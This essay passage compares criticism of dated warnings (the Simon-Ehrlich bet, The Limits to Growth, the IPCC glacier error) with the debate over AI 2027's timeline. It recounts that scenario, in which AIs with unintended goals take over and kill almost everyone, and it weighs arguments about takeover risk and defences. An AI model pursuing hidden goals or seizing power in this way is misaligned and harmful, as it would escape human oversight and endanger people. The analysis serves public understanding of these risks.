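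If Parkinson was right, the date in an AI forecast attracts criticism for the same reason the bicycle shed attracted debate. Almost anyone can have an opinion on whether 2027 is too soon, but far fewer people can judge whether a training method will give an AI the goals its makers intended. The three environmental cases below show how far critics of earlier warnings also focused on details, and how often their objections were valid.

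### The bet on five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich became famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), which said that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve. Julian Simon, an economist, thought people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes, so raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on it and let him choose the materials.

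Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the two sides put $200 on each metal and compared its inflation-adjusted price in September 1980 and September 1990. Ehrlich owed Simon $48 if a metal became 24% cheaper, and Simon owed Ehrlich the same amount if it became 24% more expensive. All five became cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

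Ehrlich did not change his mind after losing the bet. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Meadows quotes him as calling metal prices, the subject of the bet, "a minor point". He worried most about the planet's declining capacity to absorb the damage people do to it.

The other side behaved in the same way, which suggests that this wasn't just stubbornness. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three separate measures. He won within six months. Hugh Ellsaesser, the climate sceptic who lost, said Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion hadn't changed.

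Later studies give Ehrlich's excuse some support. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, worked out who would have won if the two men had made the same bet in every possible year since 1900. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the bet as an investment and asked what Ehrlich could have done with the information available in 1980.

| Analysis | What it compared | Result |
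|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, one decade at a time since 1900 | About even |
| Kiel and colleagues | All five metals over 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | All five metals over 84 periods of 25 years | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | A carefully chosen portfolio of resources | Ehrlich should win more often than not |

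The 61.6% is weaker evidence than it looks because the 99 periods overlap. For example, 1990–2000 shares nine of its ten years with 1991–2001. The data cover only about ten separate decades, so one boom can decide many of the bets. Prices soared after 2000, and 1998 to 2008 would have been Ehrlich's best period. The 1980s were among his 15 worst. Meadows reports the argument that Simon had lucky timing, because an oil crisis had pushed metal prices to a peak just before the bet began.

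So a ten-year bet on metals was close to a coin toss. Suppose that Ehrlich had a 65% chance of winning in a world that was running short of metals and a 50% chance in a world that wasn't. Someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should still have been about 41% confident in scarcity after Ehrlich lost. The result slightly favors Simon's view, but it is far too weak to treat as proof that resources will never be a problem.

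Better evidence does favour Simon on metals. According to Our World in Data, the five prices are not much different from what they were in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Measured by the hours a blue-collar worker has to work to buy them, the metals became about 89% cheaper between 1900 and 2018. But this evidence is about the supply of metals, so it is little help in judging much of what Ehrlich later worried about, such as climate change and the loss of species.

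The two sides never found a detail that both accepted as a fair test. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, on subjects such as firewood, cropland per person, ocean fisheries and deaths from AIDS. Simon refused them all. He said it was as if he had offered to bet that athletes would do better at the next Olympics, and the other side had insisted on betting on the condition of the track.

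Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak later worked out who would have won, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarizes their results in *Truth Serum*. By 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Simon had said he would rather bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply, and he would have won almost all of those, losing only on skin cancer. Caplan points out that several of the 15 trends could be expected even if life kept improving. For example, less firewood per person may be a sign of progress, because wealthy people burn very little. Both sides had chosen details that suited them, which is a good reason to decide what a detail would prove before anyone knows the outcome.

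The case against Ehrlich is still strong, partly because he chose the metals. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, says Ehrlich would have preferred an environmental measure, but he agreed to this one. If he had won, he probably wouldn't have called the result a minor point. A win would have counted in his favour, so under the distraction test his loss counts against him, even if only a little.

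His earlier forecasts, which were about major events, had also failed. The mass starvation he had predicted for the 1970s did not happen, largely because new varieties of wheat and rice produced much bigger harvests. He had also said he would take "even money" that England would not exist in the year 2000. No sensible forecaster would have put the probability anywhere near 50%, although a single wrong forecast at 50% is not unusual.

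The famine was the main claim of *The Population Bomb*, and its date was essential to the case for the policies Ehrlich wanted. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that Ehrlich wanted the United States to support compulsory sterilization in India. India's government sterilized more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, and sometimes made ration cards depend on it. The main argument for such extreme measures depended on hundreds of millions of people being about to starve. Demsas credits Ehrlich with being "remarkably specific", which is why we can say so clearly that he was wrong.

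Ehrlich's admirers have sometimes treated this failure as a side issue, mistaking an essential detail for an incidental one. He died in March 2026, and the tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that November gave his most famous book one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

Some critics think the damage went beyond Ehrlich. Discover, a science magazine, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who complains that Ehrlich cried wolf so often that many people stopped believing in real environmental threats. That may be true, but Drezner offers it as an opinion. To confirm it, someone would have to show that people who knew about the failed forecasts became less worried about other dangers than similar people who didn't.

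### *The Limits to Growth*

Meadows knew this kind of argument firsthand as lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, a think tank that, in Kovarik's words, "echoed Ehrlich's warnings". Her team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built World3, a computer model of how population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another between 1900 and 2100.

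In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world works, industrial output and food per person peaked in the early decades of the 21st century and then fell. Population started to fall some decades later. When the team doubled the supply of resources, industry grew for longer, and pollution caused the collapse instead. In other runs, people limited their numbers and their industrial output, which prevented collapse. The authors concluded that, if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. They said their graphs showed general tendencies, not exact predictions for any particular year.

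*The Limits to Growth* included a table of how long known reserves would last under different assumptions, but many critics misremember the book as saying that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. The journalist Ronald Bailey listed such dates in *Forbes* in 1989, and other writers have repeated them ever since. According to the table, gold would last 11 years if people kept using it at the current rate, nine years if their use kept growing, and 29 years if it kept growing but there was five times as much gold to find. Adding nine years to 1972 gives 1981. The same method gives 1992 for oil, but the table also showed that oil would last 50 years if reserves were five times as large.

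These dates are almost entirely incidental under the distraction test, because World3 didn't use them. Its standard run assumed that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use, so the fact that we still have gold doesn't undermine its forecast.

The critics had some reason to object, though. Known reserves are a poor guide to how much of a metal there is, because companies have little reason to look for more until they need it. Authors who print "9 years" next to "gold" should expect readers to remember the number, whatever the surrounding text says about assumptions. The error behind the table is also related to a more serious objection, that the authors underestimated people's response to scarcity.

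Economists made that objection at the time. William Nordhaus attacked an earlier version of the model in 1973 for resting on very little data and for leaving out how rising prices lead people to use less and find substitutes. A group at the University of Sussex argued in *Models of Doom* (1973) that the collapse could be put off indefinitely if technology kept improving resource supply and pollution control by a small percentage every year. If they were right, the main claim would lose most of its support. This criticism took far more work than comparing 1972 with 1981, and it is much less famous.

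Several researchers have compared the model runs with what happened later. Graham Turner found in 2008 that data from 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run fairly well, and better than the runs in which people avoided collapse. Gaya Herrington found in a 2021 update that two other runs fitted best. One has twice the resources and ends in collapse. The other has very rapid technological progress, and growth slows without a collapse.

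These comparisons are evidence against the claim that events have refuted the book, but they are only weak evidence that it was right. Most of the runs show the world economy growing until about now, and they differ mainly in what happens next. Correctly predicting that growth would continue for a few decades is little evidence in favor of a model.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, made a plainer mistake. Its 2007 report said that if the Earth kept warming at the current rate, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing "by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick, and no plausible amount of warming could melt them all in 28 years.

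The IPCC had taken the date from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. WWF had taken it from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which was based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. No published research supported it. In a 2010 letter to *Science*, Graham Cogley and three other glacier researchers traced the error and also pointed to a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov. Kotlyakov expected glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The IPCC passage contained the same two areas, which are far too large for the Himalayas, but gave the date as 2035, probably because somebody had swapped the digits.

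On 20 January 2010 the IPCC said that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that the panel had not properly applied its own standards of evidence. It stood by its broader conclusion that shrinking glaciers would reduce water supplies in regions that depend on them. The date had appeared in one paragraph of a chapter on Asia, in a report of nearly a thousand pages, and not in the summary for governments.

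The error hardly affects the claim that climate change is dangerous, and it doesn't refute the narrower claim that Himalayan glaciers are in trouble. A large 2019 assessment of the region projected that about a third of the ice would disappear by 2100 even if the world held warming to 1.5°C. But the date was essential for someone planning dams or irrigation in northern India, because a plan for losing all the ice by 2035 would look very different from a plan for losing a third of it by the end of the century.

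There is also a good argument that the critics were right to make a fuss. Most people cannot check the IPCC's work themselves, so they have to rely on its procedures, and this error got through several rounds of review. The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies that investigated the IPCC later in 2010, found that reviewers had questioned the passage before publication and that the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. When a paper for India's environment ministry disputed the rapid melting in November 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Ignoring people who point out a wrong number is stronger evidence against a report than the number itself, because it suggests that other errors could have survived the same way.

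The public seems to have cared less than the commentators. In June 2010 Jon Krosnick of Stanford University surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that 71% trusted environmental scientists at least a moderate amount, about the same as the year before. Only 13% said they knew about the alleged flaws in the IPCC's reports and thought these showed that climate scientists shouldn't be trusted.

Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found more damage in a study of "Climategate", the scandal over emails that hackers had stolen from climate researchers in November 2009. Trust in scientists fell mainly among people with conservative politics or a strongly individualistic outlook, who were already more likely to doubt climate change, as we would expect from selective scrutiny. But the researchers surveyed people a few weeks before the IPCC's correction, so the glacier error can't explain the fall. The two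 stories reached the public within about two months of each other, so later surveys can't easily separate their effects.

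## AI 2027: a detailed forecast and the arguments about its date

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. They put their date in the title, whereas the IPCC's appeared deep in a long report. Much of the argument about *AI 2027* since then has been over whether 2027 is too early.

Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, a research institute. They wrote the story with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, carried on until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and wrote it again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation as a game, and got comments from more than 100 people.

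In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AIs that each help to build the next. By September 2027 the fourth, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times the speed of human thought. In the "race" ending, American leaders don't stop because they care too much about beating China, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. By 2035 laboratories and data centres have spread across the Earth, and the closest things to people are bioengineered creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything the AIs do. The team wrote the "slowdown" ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome. In it, the United States slows down at the critical moment to make sure people can understand how its best AI reasons, and things turn out very well, at least for Americans.

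The AI 2027 team wrote a detailed story because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and weren't recommending either ending. They called the task impossible, like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but pointed out that the US military still finds it useful to play out a war over Taiwan. Writing the whole story made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. Concrete predictions would also let people check years later who had been right, so the team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

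### How 2027 got into the title

The team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project's history of these forecasts helps explain why the scenario used 2027. When the team started the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, as it had been since December 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2038 when drafting began and fell as they worked, but it never reached 2027.

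The team held a survey to choose the name. One member's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, this member thought only the last would have been better than "AI 2027". Kokotajlo had liked "What 2027 Looks Like" because it echoed his 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", but the others persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. He used "What superintelligence looks like" as an unofficial subtitle. The web address proposed for that option in the survey, superintelligence2027.com, also included the year.

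Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote that the title gained short-term attention by sacrificing credibility "come 2027", at the expense of people who were being more cooperative. He hadn't complained when it came out because he didn't expect complaining to make any difference. One of the team replied that they had interviewed Yudkowsky early on to get his advice, and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before the launch. They had never shown him the title, though, and may not have chosen it by the time of the interview. Yudkowsky accepted that staying silent might have been a mistake.

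Others defended the year in the title. One reader argued that people who believe superintelligence is close should say so loudly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and the forecasters can be corrected if they are wrong. Another thought the year would hardly matter, because if AI has plainly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the team, and if it hasn't, "AI 2029" would have been no better. That is a good argument against choosing a later year, but not against leaving the year out. "What Superintelligence Looks Like", a title without a year, didn't fit the text very well. One critic counted about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence would be like, in a story mostly about how and when it arrives.

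Yudkowsky advised saying "I don't know" rather than giving a wrong date. A reader replied that Yudkowsky had implied a date anyway, through a bet about 2030 and a remark that today's small children might not live to see kindergarten. The reader took these to suggest a median of about 2028 to 2030, which is close to Kokotajlo's but much harder to hold Yudkowsky to.

### The curve that reached infinity

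The team published five research supplements with the story. In June 2025 titotal, the commenter and computational physicist who had questioned Soares's case for ruin, published a very long critique of the timelines supplement. titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but the story kept spreading.

The supplement estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods used time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time. The forecast began with a horizon of 15 minutes, which would take 4.5 months to double. The team gave 45% weight to the possibility that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

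Under that assumption, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months but never passes it. An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into less than four years. The table compares these shrinking doubling times with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

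| Months from the start | Horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | About 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | About 7,000 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

These figures leave out a further speed-up that the forecast added for AIs helping with AI research.

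titotal's most striking point was that the 15-minute starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. If the horizon had started at a nanosecond, the curve would still have reached infinity after 45 months. A Reddit user had run a similar test on the full model, changing the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved out to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

The curve also makes the forecast date depend less on how capable an AI must be to count as a superhuman coder. One forecaster thought it would need a horizon of about six weeks of work, and Lifland thought ten years. On this curve, that 80-fold difference adds only about eight months, compared with more than two years if every doubling takes 4.5 months.

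*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* replies that how long a doubling takes depends on how capable the AIs are, not on the date, so anyone who starts the curve with weaker AIs should also start it with slower doublings. This reply works because AIs that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks today would be about 36 doublings behind the real ones. Their first doubling would take about 16 years, and the curve would reach infinity after more than 160 years.

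The reply doesn't make the date any more certain, though. The 45 months comes from dividing the first doubling time, 4.5 months, by the 10% rate at which doublings get shorter. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the result would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30. The team had chosen 10% without much evidence, and their original model treated it as fixed. titotal also found another accelerating curve that fitted the past data about as well, but on that curve AIs would have a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

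The team had two arguments for some kind of acceleration. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and doubling at a steady rate would never reach that. Second, they thought long tasks mostly need the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from one year to two should be easier than going from one minute to two. titotal doubted the second argument because AIs learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. The team conceded that their thinking had been "underdeveloped" when they published, but after more work they thought they should have given acceleration more weight.

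### What the team conceded

Titotal also pointed out some plain mistakes. For example, when titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were making AI research only 3% to 30% faster.

The cause was a bug in the model's code. AI was supposed to make research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when superhuman coders arrived. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. As a result, research was 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point instead of 1.87 times.

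Team members had also shared a graph as their prediction, though no version of the model had produced it. In describing their preferred method, the forecasters said they had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. They said the curve had informed those dates. titotal first called that description a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of the supplement's tables.

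The team had advertised rewards for finding errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. They first said that titotal's criticisms weren't strong enough to change their median much, but later said this had been too confident. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median date for superhuman coders by about nine months. Together, the corrections and improvements moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's estimates, and cut the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

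Lifland's own forecast changed less than the model's. In April 2025 his personal median for superhuman coders was already 2030, because he had allowed for the model being badly wrong. In July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections.

The two sides never agreed on what such a model is good for. titotal was happy for people to build rough models but didn't want them to base life decisions on the results. The team answered that people can't avoid guessing. Law school, for example, takes years and a lot of money before it pays off. Someone who ignores AI as too speculative when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it won't change the legal profession soon.

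That's a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't show that this model improves on the intuitions that went into it. The model did make those intuitions visible enough for a stranger to correct. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, saying that the way to get thoughtful critiques is to "post the wrong answer (at length) on the internet".

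### The date, the takeover and the team

titotal's critique was not a distraction from the claim it addressed. The date was what the supplement set out to estimate, and after the corrections its own model no longer made superhuman coders by the end of 2027 more likely than not. But a 30% chance was still high enough to support the weaker claim that they might arrive by then.

The date matters much less to the claim that AI could take over. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover is 30% likely if superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2027, because people would have little time to prepare, and 20% likely if they arrive later. The corrections would then lower the overall risk from 25.5% to 23%. The drop would be much bigger for someone who thinks a few more years would make AI almost completely safe.

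In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that the world needs a serious plan in either case. Patel thought it was also important that they disagreed about how well AIs would treat humans if they greatly outnumbered and outthought them. That question bears directly on AI takeover, and forecasting the date can't settle it.

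The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the entire chain of events. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he called it a work of fiction and supposed that it needed eight unlikely things to happen, each with a 5% chance. If these are independent, the chance of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion, which Marcus called "indistinguishable from zero". That result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he offered as a generous guess and did not work out for each step. At 50% per step, the chance would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%.

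Marcus called the probability "indistinguishable from zero" only for the story as written, in which engineered pets replace humanity within a decade. He also said that if one of the steps came late, the timeline would move back, which would delay the outcome without preventing it. He granted that AGI might arrive within ten years and that nobody is ready for it. He therefore shares some of the team's main worry, which the quotation alone doesn't show.

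Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, noticed that most critics were concentrating on the timelines. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) instead questioned whether a superintelligent AI could get rid of humanity as easily as the story describes. In the story, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, yet medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thought that a world with such medicine would also have good defences against a plague. He suggested that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of about 18.

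The bioweapon is an incidental detail of the takeover story, but Buterin made similar arguments about hacking and mass persuasion. His more general claim is that defenders with good AIs of their own could keep up with the strongest one. If that is right, an essential part of the story is wrong, and takeover becomes much less likely whichever weapon the AIs choose.

Buterin also listed conditions for the defence to work, including that local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security and that the AI can't switch off every other country's defences at once. In the "race" ending, the AIs already have that kind of power. The disagreement is therefore about whether one AI would get so far ahead, which Buterin thought people could still influence. Here the date does affect takeover, because he thought his argument became stronger the more time people had to build defences.

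The mistakes that titotal found matter most to readers who took the forecast on trust. Hardly anyone who visited the website was going to read the code, so the graphs were persuasive partly because they looked rigorous. The misleading graph and the unused curve are good reasons to put less trust in how the team presented its date, but weaker reasons to doubt its account of takeover, which readers can judge for themselves. The team's response to criticism counts in its favour. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid for the criticism and published how far it moved their forecast, whereas the IPCC's chairman had called a correct objection "voodoo science".

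### The headlines about a delay

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but a median of around 2030 puts the odds of that closer to even. Marcus also said that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, "and never was", a firmer claim about a date than any the team had made. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, was angry at having been misled.

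More stories followed in the winter, when the team released a new model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal exactly how long was left. The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the coverage:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027.
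- Several newspapers compared the old mode with a new figure that was closer to a median, which made the change look bigger than it was.
- Several also presented the new model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's estimates, which gave later dates.

The team accepted some of the blame for the second error because they hadn't reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. They also changed the default to Kokotajlo's estimates.

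The trade press made similar mistakes. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) said the team had predicted that AIs would "likely" be coding on their own by 2027, and that superintelligence might now emerge closer to 2034. In AI 2027's scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so readers would think the forecast had slipped by more than six years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, a slightly different milestone, had slipped by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The article also called 2027 a "central estimate", which most people would take to mean a median or an average.

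The team also complained that the coverage left out takeoff, the time it takes to get from something like AGI to vastly superhuman AI. They thought forecasting takeoff was at least as important as forecasting timelines, but said it gets "far less attention". In the story, takeoff lasts about a year. A 20-year takeoff starting in 2027 would give people far more time to notice that their AIs had bad goals and do something about it than a takeoff of a few weeks starting in 2040. Takeoff speed therefore matters more to the risk of takeover than the starting date, but it is much harder to put in a headline. Here the date does seem to have distracted people, and the team's choice of title contributed to that.

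### A year of corrections in both directions

The scenario was detailed enough for the team to grade its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
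|---|---|
| 85% on a standard coding test by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A company valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Coding time horizons | 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph |

They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Such judgements are easier to skew than a test score, and the two men were assessing their own predictions. The 65% also depends on how they combined the results. When they averaged the individual predictions instead of averaging categories first, they got 75%, but they thought this was a worse measure.

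At 65% of the story's pace, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The two forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. On this evidence, the story's takeoff date was a year or two too early.

Then, in April 2026, the AI Futures Project brought forward its medians for AIs that match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by about 18 months. One reason was that time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo now thought they were doubling every four months rather than every 5.5. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. The second change shows how much the forecast still depended on judgement.

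A much bigger change came in November, when the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

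The post was subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All six authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company reaches roughly this point when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AIs able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause.

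Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. Most of these methods drew on METR's findings or on reports from inside AI companies, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence for those dates than it looks.

Other people were changing their minds at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including Patel's new view that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, but also included a section on the many sceptics. Croxton (2026) ran under the headline *'I was seriously wrong'*, with experts thinking superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The word "may" kept the uncertainty that the previous winter's stories had lost.

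### Tadepalli's dissent

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first objects that METR studied only how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AIs will automate this research. They doubt that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, because AIs may still need data from the rest of the world that they can't collect quickly, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

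Tadepalli also thinks AI caused less of the speed-up than METR supposed. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic increased that power at twice the usual rate, this alone could make progress about 1.24 times as fast.

The third objection is about how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had used a more cautious figure of seven in the explainer, but later worked out that a company with a sevenfold boost would do better to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up its best AIs. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the AIs. That implies a boost of only about 1.3 times, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to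 12%. Tadepalli expected the true figure to be slightly higher.

These criticisms concern essential details. If Tadepalli is right that AI is contributing much less than METR thought, the November forecast loses its most important piece of evidence, and the case for an immediate pause weakens. The first objection matters most for the risk of takeover, since an AI that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything else would find it much harder to take over the world. But the data cover OpenAI, while METR's estimate was about Anthropic, so both could be accurate.

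The next two years should help settle some of this. Suppose a reader is equally confident in Kokotajlo and Erdil, and takes Kokotajlo to give a 50% chance of expert-beating AI before 2029 and Erdil to give 20%. If such AI arrives before 2029, the reader's confidence in Kokotajlo should rise to 71%. Otherwise, it should fall to 38%.

### What the title gained and cost

*AI 2027* reached far more people than most AI research. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched the team's interview with Patel. A later video about it got millions of views. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. When members of the team proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios introduced them as the people behind *AI 2027*, so the first scenario helped draw attention to a very different message.

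Nobody knows how much of the attention AI 2027 received was due to its title. The team also included a former OpenAI insider and a popular blogger, and the story reads like a thriller. Some readers thought no other title would have attracted as much attention, which is plausible, but nobody tested an alternative on the public.

The drawback of having a year in the name is easier to see. It encouraged people to treat a most likely date as a promise and a modest change of mind as a retraction. To prevent this, the team added a note to the front page on 22 November 2025 explaining what the year meant, but eWeek still got it wrong in a story published more than six weeks later. Most people who hear about a forecast will learn its name without reading the notes on its website.

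Marcus thinks the scenario did a greater harm. He argues that stories about imminent superintelligence work as advertising for the companies building it, and that a plot about beating China encourages the US and Chinese governments to race. If he is right, the scenario may have sped up what it warned about. Marcus gives no evidence that the scenario changed anyone's investment or policy, and the companies' leaders were already predicting AGI within five years. His criticism also applies to any persuasive story with a short timeline, whether or not its title includes a year.

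Publishing the detailed scenario still looks worthwhile, because it gave people predictions they could grade and drew criticism that improved the forecast. Almost all of that would have happened under a title without a year. The strongest argument for keeping the year is that the team wanted people to prepare for something that might be very close, and a title like "What Superintelligence Looks Like" conveys no urgency. Whether including the year was worth the confusion depends partly on what happens by the end of 2027. By the team's own figures, 2027 could easily end without AIs that can do all white-collar work, and many people who know only the title would then conclude that the whole warning had been wrong.

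## Short general warnings and the scrutiny they escape

A warning with no date can't be misread the way the title of *AI 2027* was, and one without a story has no plot details, such as a bioweapon, for critics to dispute. The best-known general warnings about AI are a statement on extinction from May 2023, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from September 2025, and a call to ban superintelligence from October 2025.

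### Twenty-two words on extinction

The organisers of the 2023 statement deliberately kept it to 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was trying to avoid the distraction problem. He thought that a longer statement could bury the core message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks also wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about the exact risks or what to do about them. He thought a list of 30 possible policies "dilutes the message". He may have had a point, since the drug advertisements seemed milder when they listed dry mouth beside stroke.

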